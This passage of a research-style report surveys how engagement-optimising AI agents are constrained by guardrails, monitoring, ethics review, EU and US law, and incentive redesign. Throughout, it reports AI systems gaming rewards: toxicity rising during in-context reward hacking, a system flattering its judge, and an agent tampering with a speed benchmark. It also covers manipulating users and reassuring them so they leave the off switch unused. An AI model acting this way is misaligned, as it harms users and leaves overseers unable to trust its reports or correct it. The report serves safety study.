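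Harms pass through the checks only when the guardrail's mistakes coincide with what earns reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a simple example of a mistake that does no damage. If a score overstates the quality of every output by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so the highest-scoring output is still the best one. Engagement-maximising agents are a worrying case because some things that harm people, such as flattery and provocation, also earn engagement.

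A language model can exploit a score without further training, which researchers call in-context reward hacking. The model revises its work in response to feedback, and over several rounds the score rises while a side effect gets worse. In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking models to revise tweets repeatedly for more engagement. Toxicity tended to rise in 76% of GPT-4's runs and 85% of those by the largest Llama model they tested, compared with about half expected by chance. A filter designed to stop harmful requests only lowered GPT-4's figure to 74%. Such filters look for malicious instructions, and the instruction to increase engagement was harmless.

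One remedy has the model write three to five safety constraints for the task before it starts. The model then generates several candidates, combines and edits them, and selects for safety and usefulness. If every candidate breaks the constraints, it stops. With this method, toxicity tended to rise in only 37% of GPT-4's runs. In a separate set of simulated tasks with software tools, unsafe behaviour fell from 22% to 7% of cases, while the helpfulness score fell from 7.57 to 7.28.

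These results are useful, but the models are old by 2026 standards, and another model estimated the engagement, so no real readers took part. A simpler prompt telling the model to put safety first did better on toxicity with two of the four models. The method also selects tweets by a toxicity score, so it can miss harms that the score doesn't detect, such as a polite tweet that misleads people.

Model judges have the same weakness. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that rewrote its own prompts to get better at finding software defects. After one rewrite copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, the judge accepted 80.0% of the system's explanations, up from 23.1%, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. The judge had agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the small set used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set.

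A guardrail kept separate from the main score can still let through harms it doesn't test for. In *InferenceBench* (2026), agents had to make a language model run faster while keeping at least 95% of its original accuracy. One agent tampered with the speed measurement and reported an impossible 118 million tokens (pieces of text) per second. Its system passed the accuracy check with 122 correct answers, just above the required 121.6. The narrow pass could be a coincidence, but even a stricter accuracy check wouldn't have tested whether the speed was real.

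This is a reason to keep some measures of harm out of a development agent's reward and its records of past experiments. Those measures also become less reliable if the agent learns the results and tries again. A company can replace a guardrail that has become unreliable, but Wahi notes that the policy may then adapt to the fix, so each replacement needs testing against the agent's newest behaviour as well as the behaviour that prompted it.

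### Finding the people at risk and asking them later

If a company can identify the vulnerable group, testing that group separately makes a concentrated harm much easier to detect. In the example with 2% of users, the effect within the group is 10 points instead of 0.2, so the company needs only about a fiftieth as many users in total to detect it, assuming equally variable outcomes. Even a crude label helps. If a company flags 10% of users, including half of the susceptible people, harm in the flagged group rises by 1 point, twice the margin. Splitting users by age or subscription doesn't help if susceptible people are spread evenly across the categories.

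Delayed surveys address slow harms, and some evidence suggests they would detect lasting effects. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) measured people's responses to manipulative chatbot messages and found that some effects on their behaviour were still present a week later. Recovery was also weaker after repeated exposure. However, a week is short compared with months of daily use, and effects that persist are different from harms that first appear after the test.

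Asking users later doesn't help if the chatbot has changed how they judge it. This is a problem for OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction, since someone who depends on a chatbot may remain very satisfied with it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures other outcomes, including changes in people's beliefs and the decisions they make when something real is at stake. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. They also record how often a model uses manipulative tactics, so a company could notice the tactics even if users were pleased with the result. Such studies are too slow to run on every change a development agent proposes, but a company could run them on a sample of its releases.

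### Limits for each user and each conversation

A limit can also vary with the user, as in the SafeCRS recommender. *PSG-Agent* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of over-the-counter painkillers, which may be fine for most adults but dangerous for somebody taking blood thinners. The system reads a person's chat history and infers stable traits, such as health conditions, along with their current emotional state. It scores each request's risk from 0 to 100 and allows the request, allows it with safeguards, offers an alternative or refuses. Further checks examine the agent's plan, its use of tools, what it stores in memory and its final reply.

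The system outperformed two existing guardrails on a test of about 2,900 cases. The researchers wrote 132 of these by hand and generated the rest with GPT-4o. Experts checked 200 cases and rated the decision labelled correct as high quality in 86% of them. The test shows that a system can adapt its limits to a written profile, but not that it can accurately infer real people's vulnerabilities or that its users come to less harm.

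If an agent rewarded for engagement can also see this kind of profile, it may use it to target people it can exploit. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot used similar information to find such people. A safer design would give the profile only to the guardrail and prevent the agent from inferring too much of it from repeated refusals.

Checking each reply separately misses harm that builds up over a conversation. If every reply carries a 0.1% chance of pushing somebody into serious dependence, and the chances are independent, the risk over 500 replies is 39%. Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, try to limit the total. They divide a person's relationship with a chatbot into five stages, which run from using it as a tool to replacing human relationships with it. The system can't observe the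 stage directly, so it estimates it from the person's messages. Before replying, it considers plans for the next several turns and keeps only those that satisfy

min over user models θ of P(no harmful stage in the next L turns | θ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Each θ is one possible account of how the user reacts, and δ is the highest acceptable risk. The system then chooses the first step of a plan that also leaves many useful ways to continue. Taking the minimum protects the user even if the least favourable account is correct.

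The guarantee holds only if one of these accounts describes the real person. Picano and Niyato tested the method in simulation, where they could ensure that one did. When protective replies had little effect on users, the method reduced harm while staying about as useful as a filter with memory. Nobody yet knows how well the five stages describe real relationships with chatbots, or how accurately a system can estimate those stages.

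Companies have begun to use simpler versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which the whole conversation reveals that somebody intends self-harm or violence, but no single message does. The model improved on all of them. OpenAI also evaluated it with a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations. These tests concern recognising danger that the user brings to the conversation, and don't directly measure whether months of talking to the chatbot made the user worse.

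### A veto for reviewers

The expert testers were the only check that gave a warning before the GPT-4o launch, but one success is weak evidence for giving reviewers a veto. Testers may have had similar doubts about many updates that turned out to be harmless, and nobody outside the company knows how many. OpenAI could find out by recording each tester's verdict before the A/B results arrive and comparing it with what happens over the following months.

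Reviewers can't talk to every version when a development agent runs 100 experiments a week. They could examine every change to the reward and every version due for full release, and read a random sample of conversations from the rest. The sample would have to include many conversations from people at higher risk, since a random sample of 200 would contain only about four from a group that makes up 2% of users.

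Commercial pressure can also lead a company to overrule a reviewer's veto. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. If the people who can overrule a reviewer are judged on daily active users, they could do so again when an A/B test is favourable.

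## What limits do ethics review and law impose on such agents?

A company can overrule its own reviewers but can't waive conditions set by an ethics board or a legislature. Health trials provide the most detailed public record of learning agents working under such conditions. Two of the best-documented examples are Oralytics, the tooth-brushing trial, and HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk. Both come from the research group of Susan Murphy, a statistician at Harvard.

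### Limits on how often the agent prompts

*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the second version of the HeartSteps app, built for a 90-day trial with people with mildly raised blood pressure. Five times a day, the agent decides whether to suggest a walk. It never suggests one when sensors indicate that the person might be driving. At other times, the probability of sending a suggestion must stay between 0.1 and 0.8, whatever the agent has learned.

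These bounds exist mainly for scientific reasons, not to protect participants. They force the agent to keep exploring, and they keep the logs usable for testing other policies afterwards. With a minimum probability of 0.1, no logged suggestion can have an importance weight above 10. The upper bound gives participants only limited protection, since an agent that always used 0.8 would send all five suggestions on about a third of days. The lower bound can even be bad for participants whom the suggestions don't help, because the agent is not allowed to stop sending them.

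The agent also has to account for the burden on users, because too many suggestions can annoy people or teach them to ignore the app. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) warns that HeartSteps can't explore arbitrarily. The agent tracks a "dosage" that it multiplies by 0.95 at each decision point and raises by 1 if the person has received a suggestion since the last one. A suggestion keeps about three-quarters of its weight after a day. The agent favours sending another only if the expected immediate gain in steps exceeds the expected later loss at the current dosage.

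Oralytics handles burden more simply. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* sets the reward at brushing quality minus a penalty for each prompt. Quality is the number of seconds spent brushing, minus any seconds of pressing too hard. It can't exceed 180, so the agent earns no extra reward by encouraging people to over-brush. The penalty depends on the person's past week, with recent days counting for more, and the team tuned its parameters, ξ₁ and ξ₂, in simulations.

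| Share of recent decision points with a prompt | Cost if recent brushing quality is above 111 seconds | Cost if it is 111 seconds or less |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% to 80% | ξ₁ | 0 |
| Above 80% | ξ₁ + ξ₂ | ξ₂ |

This soft penalty doesn't count annoyance as a harm in itself. The team judged each version of the reward by how well people brushed in total, so burden matters only because it makes later prompts less effective. If prompts irritated people without changing how well they brushed, the team would have no reason under this method to raise the penalty.

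HeartSteps's early data show that such a penalty can react too slowly. One of the first eight participants responded well at first, but the estimated effect of a suggestion began to fall around 10 July 2019. The agent didn't start sending noticeably fewer suggestions until about 16 July, some thirty decision points later. For another participant, the estimated effect fell below zero, but the agent kept sending suggestions with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. Liao and colleagues thought this was probably too often and began revising the algorithm.

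### Monitoring and fallback

Before the Oralytics trial, the team set upper and lower limits on the number of prompts a person should receive. Staff checked the counts on a dashboard every day and contacted the engineers if a count fell outside the limits (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024, *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*). The lower limit matters because a participant who gets no prompts loses the benefit of the treatment.

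The team also sorted possible faults by urgency. Red faults harm participants' experience or ruin the data, yellow faults stop the agent from learning or choosing properly, and green faults only need to be recorded for later analysis. A good fallback can turn a red fault into a yellow one. Every morning, the system scheduled each person's prompts for the next 70 days, and the phone kept the latest schedule it had received. If the agent failed, the phone followed that schedule.

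The team needed all of its fallbacks between October 2023 and February 2024.

| Fault | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The learning service went down twice, each time over two days | 23, then 24 | Phones used their saved schedules |
| The service couldn't read its database on three occasions | 1, 1 and 5 | It sent each prompt with probability one half |
| Data on app use were missing in two spells, eight days in all | 1 each time | It left the affected data out of its updates |

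Automatic checks missed some problems. Early in the trial, staff noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The agent was working, but another program had timed out before receiving its response and sent blank schedules to some phones. Engineers fixed this the next business day. A separate engineering fault made the data from 7 of the 79 participants unusable.

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares Oralytics with MiWaves, a 30-day trial with 122 young adults who used cannabis. MiWaves is closer to a commercial system because it rewarded its agent when participants engaged with the app and its messages. On the first day, researchers removed some fraudulent participants from the trial but not from the agent's records, so one person received the choice meant for another.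 The engineers fixed the mismatch within a day.

The checks for too many or too few prompts never found a violation in either trial. This is weak evidence that the agents were well behaved, because both could send at most two prompts a day. Most of the faults came from servers, databases and the links between programs. A company that checks only its agent's learned policy would miss these faults.

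### What stayed fixed, and what the agents achieved

The Oralytics agent updated its estimates every week, but it couldn't change its reward, its limits or its learning method. Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* that the HeartSteps team also makes design changes only between deployments. They argue that unplanned changes make it hard to know what treatment people received. The team can even change the goal between trials. The second version of HeartSteps rewarded steps in the half hour after each decision. The third will target people's feelings about exercise, because later research suggested that these predict lasting habits better than short bursts of activity do.

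The published results are modest. Seven of the first eight HeartSteps participants walked more after the suggestions began, and the average gain was 125 steps per half-hour window. But the study compared each person with their own first week and had no control group, so the gain might have other causes. In Oralytics, Trella and colleagues found good evidence that the agent had learned to prompt in some situations, such as the evening after a week of poor brushing and few prompts. A similar pattern for mornings was consistent with chance. Every participant had the agent, so the trial can't show whether people brushed better than they would have without it.

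A larger trial gives better evidence that learning agents can help. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* reports step counts for 7,711 people. In the second month, people with the learning agent walked 490 more steps a day than before the study. Daily steps rose by 289 in the control group and by about 350 in each of two other comparison groups.

### What a company could copy

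Trella and colleagues expect many of their monitoring ideas to work for advertisements and tests of app designs. Companies could copy the fixed limits on message counts, the saved schedules and the fault categories, but they would have to choose their fallbacks more carefully. A fallback that sends a prompt with probability one half is safe when the worst result is two reminders a day to brush one's teeth, but it wouldn't be safe for a marketing system with hundreds of possible messages.

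The rest of the arrangement is harder to transfer. Participants in Oralytics agreed to take part, and the trial excluded people with serious health problems or unstable living situations that might interfere with the data, whereas a feed serves everyone who opens it. US research ethics rules mainly cover studies that the federal government funds or that support applications to the FDA, so a company testing a feed on its own users usually doesn't need an ethics board's approval. A frozen protocol would also rule out a development agent.

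With only 79 participants, staff could check each person's count every day, which nobody could do for a million users. But a trial that small can easily miss rare harms. If the prompts seriously harmed one person in a hundred, there would be a 45% chance that none of the participants was affected. Ethics review therefore has to rely on limiting in advance what the agent can do. A large platform could detect rarer harms if it measured them, but it would expose far more people to them.

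*Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the protocol for a separate year-long HeartSteps trial, includes interviews with participants about their experience at the end of the trial. Companies could also adopt this practice, which can reveal problems that never appear in the logs.

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Most commercial agents face only legal limits. The strictest in the EU is Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and those that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The first ban also requires that the techniques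 appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques can cover a system that learned to manipulate people without anyone wanting it to, according to February 2025 guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive. For example, the system might have picked up the techniques in training because they earned better ratings from people. This closely matches the experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which a chatbot learned to exploit gullible simulated users. Gullibility isn't on the Act's list of vulnerabilities, so a case like that would probably have to rely on the ban on manipulative techniques.

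An A/B test can supply part of the evidence. If more people take out a loan in the treated group than in the control group, the system led some of them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The test doesn't show whether the technique was manipulative or the harm significant. The Act also allows ordinary advertising that complies with other laws, so a rise in purchases alone isn't evidence of a breach.

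### Duties on large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act mostly regulates process. Article 27 requires online platforms, except small ones, to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks, including risks to minors, elections and mental well-being, every year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find, for instance by testing and adapting their algorithms. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling.

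The Commission enforced the duty to assess risks before a launch in April 2024, when it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that gave people points for watching and liking videos. TikTok had launched the app without first assessing its addictive effects. It agreed to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently, and the Commission made that promise binding in August.

A rewards programme is easy to recognise as a major launch, but a development agent that makes 100 small changes a week might never make one that counts as critical, even if the changes together have a large effect. The annual assessment should cover their combined effect, but by then users would have experienced up to a year of changes. A company could fill this gap by treating the development agent itself as the new function and assessing everything it is permitted to change.

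The Commission is also investigating engagement features in general. In July 2026, it made a preliminary finding that infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram may break the Act, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*. The company can respond before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

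### A proposal for an off switch

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 rules on unfair commercial practices. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act*, EU consumer law would for the first time directly address features designed to maximise engagement, such as persistent notifications and autoplay. The proposal would also restrict personalisation that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text before it can become law.

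Users would have the right to turn off addictive features, but the features could stay on by default. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that several members of the European Parliament consider this too weak. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian Social Democrat, objects that hiding a switch in the settings leaves all the responsibility with users. Her group wants addictive features to stay off until a user explicitly agrees to them.

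The critics have a good case when development agents are involved. An agent rewarded for engagement could test where to place the switch and how to word it, and keep whichever version the fewest people use. A safe default would reduce the problem, but the agent could still test ways of getting people to agree to change it. The default also matters because, as in the experiment on X, switching a feed off later may not undo its effects.

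### State laws in the US

Some US states regulate feeds for minors. New York's SAFE for Kids Act requires a parent's consent for feeds personalised from a minor's data and for notifications about those feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. The act takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. California has a similar law. At the end of 2024, a federal court blocked its limits on notification times on free-speech grounds, but in September 2025 an appeals court let the state enforce most of its restrictions on feeds.

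Other state laws cover companion chatbots, which are designed to sustain something like a personal relationship. New York's has applied since November 2025 and California's since January 2026. Both require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires operators to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. California requires the same for users known to be minors, and the reminder must also suggest a break. Neither law limits what the operator may reward the chatbot for.

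The table compares what these rules limit with what software could check. The age limits work only if the service knows which users are minors.

| Rule | What it mainly limits | What an automated check could test |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Outcomes of certain techniques | Signs of manipulation in sampled messages, but not whether harm is legally significant |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Process | Whether the published parameters match the inputs the recommender uses |
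| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Process | Whether an assessment exists and came before the launch, but not whether it is adequate |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Actions | Whether the unprofiled feed stays the same when only a test account's viewing history changes |
| Proposed off switch | Actions | Whether the features stop and stay off |
| State laws on minors' feeds | Actions | Which data the feed uses, and when notifications go out |
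| State laws on companion chatbots | Actions and process | Whether reminders appear on time, and how the chatbot responds in simulated crises |

Software can fully check only the narrower rules. A company could build those checks into its release system, where a development agent can't edit them, but passing them is weak evidence that users are better off.

### Is "significant harm" too vague?

An engineer could object that nobody can train an agent to stay below a limit that has no number. The AI Act doesn't specify how many hours of lost sleep or how much debt counts as significant, so a company has no value to use for d, the limit in a CMDP. Two lawyers might also disagree about the same system. Companies might then ignore the rule or abandon harmless products out of caution.

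One reply is that the agent can optimise within stricter limits set by the company, while people judge whether the legal term applies. The company can base these limits on the factors in the Commission's guidelines, which include the severity of the harm, whether it builds up over time, how vulnerable the people are and whether the effects are reversible. For example, it could set separate caps for teenagers or require surveys after three months. The Oralytics team did something similar when it turned "too many prompts" into a number that staff could check.

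A reward-optimising agent can go right up to a precise legal limit. If the law allowed ten notifications a day and each one earned reward, the agent would learn to send ten. A broad standard can still apply to harms that nobody anticipated, including those an agent causes while staying within every numerical limit.

The reply is convincing about how to design the agent, but less convincing about whether companies will choose strict limits. A company that turns the law into metrics itself can choose ones it already meets. Outside audits help, and the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to have one every year, but enforcement is slow. The Commission opened its inquiry into addictive design at Facebook and Instagram in May 2024 and didn't reach a preliminary finding until July 2026. A development agent running 100 experiments a week would have run more than 11,000 in that time.

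## How do guardrails compare with changing the agent's incentives?

Caps, release tests and laws restrict what an agent may do, but they usually leave its reward alone. The agent still gets more reward by changing users in ways the guardrail doesn't cover, so training will tend to teach it to do so. Some researchers have instead tried to remove the reward for changing users. If an agent gets no extra reward from a user's changed tastes, it has no incentive to change them, even in ways that no engineer thought to forbid.

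A cap on opt-outs fails when a harm doesn't lead people to opt out, while removing an incentive fails when the agent does harm by accident. Krueger and colleagues point out that accidental harm can happen even when it brings the agent no reward. They also distinguish an agent with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to keep them fixed. An agent rewarded for keeping preferences fixed might work against changes that come from good arguments or new evidence.

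### Penalising shifts in preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting how a new recommender would change its users' preferences and penalising those changes during training, before anyone receives its recommendations.

The prediction comes from a model of users trained on old logs. The logs record what people saw and chose, but not what they wanted. The researchers therefore assume that people are more likely to choose items that match their tastes, and train a neural network to infer tastes that would explain the recorded choices. To test a new recommender, they let it pick a set of items, use the network to simulate a person's choice, add that choice to the person's history, and repeat.

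The penalty needs a standard for acceptable change. Carroll and colleagues call changes that designers trust "safe shifts", and use two rough versions. One is no change from the person's initial tastes. The other is the "natural" shift, meaning the change that would occur if a recommender picked items at random. The agent then maximises

V(tastes now) + ν₁V(initial tastes) + ν₂V(tastes after a random feed),

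where V is how much the recommended items are worth to a person with those tastes, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. If the agent gives someone a new taste and then caters to it, the first term rises but the other two usually fall. This is still a soft penalty.

The test used simulated users who all started with similar tastes. Users with certain other tastes chose more predictably, so an agent could gain by moving users towards them. The table shows the average total value per user, with all three terms weighted equally.

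| Recommender | Tastes now | Initial tastes | Tastes after a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon agent without a penalty earned the most engagement, but people with their original tastes would have found its recommendations worthless. The penalty corrected this and lowered engagement by about 30%, a drop that Carroll and colleagues call slight. The penalised agents were trained to maximise the sum in the last column, so their high scores there show mainly that training worked.

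Those agents learned directly from the simulated users. A company would want to train its agent on a learned model of users instead, to avoid experimenting on real people. Trained this way, the penalised long-horizon agent still achieved a sum of 15.52. But the model's estimate for the agent without a penalty was too high, at 7.17 when the true sum was 3.36. The model ranked the penalised agents higher, but its errors were largest for the agents that changed users most.

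The natural shift is also hard to define. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users with people who could see all the available content and had full control over how their tastes developed. A random feed is a stand-in for this, and its effect depends on the catalogue. If three-quarters of a service's videos are provocative, a random feed will be mostly provocative too, and the "natural" user may develop a taste for provocation. The penalty also counts good changes as deviations, such as when a recommender introduces someone to jazz and they come to love it. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution.

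### Ignoring reward that comes through a changed user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the reward an agent gets by changing what people want. A recommendation can lead to reward along two causal paths. On the direct path, a person sees an article, likes it and clicks. On the indirect path, the article changes what the person wants, which leads them to click more on later articles. A path-specific objective counts only the direct path. Training calculates later rewards using the tastes the person would have developed after some default action, whatever the agent actually showed.

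In the paper's example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but somebody is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. A path-specific agent scores its plans as if the person were still on the path, so pushing them gains nothing and the agent goes the long way.

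The same calculation changes which articles the agent shows the reader in the earlier example. Seeing one provocative article raised that reader's chance of clicking on the next from 0.30 to 0.60, so two provocative articles earned 0.90 expected clicks and two calm ones earned 0.80. With a calm article as the default, the path-specific objective scores the second provocative article at 0.30, as if the reader hadn't seen the first. The provocative pair now scores 0.60, less than the calm pair's 0.80, so the agent shows two calm articles.

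The agent still responds to changes that it didn't plan. When Farquhar and colleagues made their agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident and then took the short way. With the person already in the river, that was a sensible way to get the ice cream. Similarly, a feed that provoked a reader through random exploration would then show more provocative articles, because the reader now clicks on them more often than on calm ones.

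Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service. They tried three ways of estimating how tastes would develop by default. All three slowed the drift in readers' interests without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. The simulation makes people more interested in whatever they see, so even a completely random recommender caused some drift.

The method is therefore safe only if users' tastes are stable, which Farquhar and colleagues use to mean that an agent is unlikely to damage them by accident. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and are influenced from many directions. The experiment on X gives reason to doubt this, since the feed may have shifted political attitudes by accident. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the content a person finds most interesting might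 radicalise them. An agent could then radicalise people just by recommending what interests them.

Dropping the indirect path can also make the agent ignore losses it causes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of clickbait, which earns clicks now but leaves users disillusioned and less satisfied later. If an agent judges its actions by the tastes users would have had without it, it ignores this disillusionment and keeps showing clickbait. A notification agent could ignore users' growing annoyance for the same reason.

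Designers also have to decide which parts of a person to protect. In the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected readers' interests but let the agent build loyalty to the service. A company worried about compulsive use might want to protect people from that too. Ordinary experiments can't measure a path-specific effect over more than one step, because nobody can observe how a reader would respond if they had seen an article but kept the tastes of someone who hadn't. To estimate the effect, the company would need a simulation or further assumptions.

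### Shortening the agent's horizon

A company can avoid modelling users' tastes by training the agent to maximise only the next response. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives two reasons why this removes some harmful influence. Some kinds of influence take several steps, so a short-sighted agent can't learn them. Others lower reward at first and raise it only later. In the paper's example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so showing him the first one gives the agent a reward of −100. Seeing it makes him a believer, and each later one gives 100. Influencing Bob increases total reward only if the agent looks at least three steps ahead.

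An agent with a short horizon also ignores delayed consequences. Clickbait earns reward at the first step and may stop being worthwhile once the agent counts the later loss of trust, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon could reward the agent for encouraging addictive use, so no single horizon removes every harmful incentive.

Repeated retraining can undo the benefit of a short horizon. Suppose a model ranks articles by average clicks and is regularly retrained on recent logs. At first it ranks calm articles above provocative ones, because they average 0.40 clicks and provocative ones 0.30. Through exploration, each recommendation has a 1% chance of being a provocative article, and seeing one permanently increases a reader's taste for them. After 41 recommendations, just over a third of readers have seen one, and provocative articles average slightly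 more than 0.40 clicks. After the next retraining, the model ranks them first for everybody, even though every version optimised only for the next click.

A related effect explains why some short-sighted learners in Krueger and colleagues' tests cooperated with their future selves. A learner that usually repeats its last choice mostly sees the payoffs for cooperating twice in a row or refusing twice in a row. It can therefore estimate that cooperating earns 0 and refusing earns −0.5, even though refusing always earns 0.5 more at that moment.

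In these cases, the learner picks up the behaviour without being rewarded for its long-term effects. An outer loop that selects between versions, as described earlier, restores the long-term incentive itself. Farquhar and colleagues' tests help explain why moving learners between copies of the news service didn't prevent this. The swapping at first reduced drift by slowing learning, but later it made the recommender more accurate and increased drift.

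### Replacing unsafe actions

Like other guardrails, a safety filter leaves the agent's incentives unchanged, but it accounts for consequences several steps ahead. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea from robotics to agents built on language models. The filter relies on a safe set, which contains every situation from which the agent can still avoid failure. When a monitor predicts that the agent's next action would leave this set, a fallback policy replaces the action with a safer one. An ideal filter would prevent every avoidable failure, whereas a constrained Markov decision process often limits an average cost.

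In the paper's shopping test, an agent must bring a cart under a $50 budget before checkout. Suppose it can remove five items from a cart of eight, priced at $30, $25, $20, $20, $18, $17, $16 and $15 (these prices are invented). Removing the five most expensive leaves $48. If the agent removes the $15 item first, the lowest total it can reach with its other four removals is $51. A filter should therefore block that first removal, although a check of only the next step would approve it because it makes the cart cheaper.

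Pandya and colleagues trained a small Llama model as the filter and tested it on eight starting carts. It met the budget in seven, up from five before training. GPT-4o also met it in seven without special training. Eight carts are too few to show a reliable difference. In a larger driving simulation, the trained model reached its goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. But its monitor flagged only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback couldn't recover.

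Another test is closer to the case of agents that act on people. The filter gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. The researchers supplied the correct steering action, so the filter only had to learn how to get the driver to take it. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who listened only to urgent advice, they rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and the filter learned to stress the danger and put its instructions in capitals. The guardrail had itself become an agent that learned to influence the driver. That is useful when a car is about to hit something, but a chatbot's guardrail that learned to persuade users would need its own limits.

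A safe set is harder to define for a person than for a vehicle. A car fails if it hits something or leaves the road. Sensors can measure how close it is to doing so, and engineers understand how steering and braking change its position. There is no comparable measure of how close someone is to depending on a chatbot, and the same message can affect two people differently. Farquhar and colleagues note that there may be no ethical way to rank some human states, such as political views, so designers may have no defensible place to draw a boundary. It is also unclear what the agent should do as a fallback, because saying nothing can harm someone in a crisis. Safety filters are therefore better at enforcing limits that people can state clearly, such as a spending cap or a ban on messages at night, than at controlling changes in what someone wants.

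### Learning from people and letting them intervene

Another approach relies on people's judgement. People compare or rate an agent's outputs, a reward model learns to predict these judgements, and the agent trains on the predictions. People can also correct the agent later or switch it off. Nobody has to list every harm in advance, but the method depends on the agent not distorting people's judgement.

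*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* argues that ordinary chatbot training comes close to maximising how favourably a person judges the chatbot after it has influenced them. A rater judges a reply after reading it, so flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding a mistake can all raise the rating. A short horizon doesn't prevent this, because the influence and the rating happen in the same step. The thumbs-up reward in the GPT-4o update had this weakness.

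An agent can weaken an off switch in a similar way, by persuading users not to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each week 20% of a harmful chatbot's remaining users realise that it is bad for them and switch it off. The average user then stays for five weeks. If the chatbot learns to reassure people so well that only 5% leave each week, the average rises to twenty weeks. If the chatbot is rewarded for use, its reward quadruples, even though the switch still works perfectly.

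One remedy is to get feedback from people the agent hasn't influenced. Farquhar and colleagues describe an earlier proposal, decoupled approval, which rewards the agent based on a judgement about a different action from the one it took. If the agent's action sways the rater, the distorted judgement doesn't directly reward that action. A company could also ask reviewers who don't use the product, although a persuasive reply might sway them too.

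Personalised reward models give the agent more information about how to influence each person. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts a user's wishes towards its own goals and then appears to serve the user by satisfying those wishes. The paper argues that this is a risk but doesn't measure how often it happens.

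### Whose judgement counts?

Even an undistorted judgement reflects a person's view at one moment. Suppose someone asks an assistant to help them eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order a burger. If the assistant refuses, it overrides what the person wants now. If it always obeys the latest request and its reward is the person's future satisfaction, it may learn to soothe their health worries until they stop caring. They would then be content with a change that would have horrified them earlier.

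*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight possible goals for an agent in this position.

| What the agent maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Reward as the person judges it at each moment | It may pay to make people easier to satisfy |
| Total reward as the final self judges it | The agent can change people first and win their approval afterwards |
| Total reward as the initial self judges it | It can lock people into old views, or make their later selves miserable |
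| Reward as judged by the person they would have become without the agent | It gives up on improving that person's judgement, and can still reward harmful influence |
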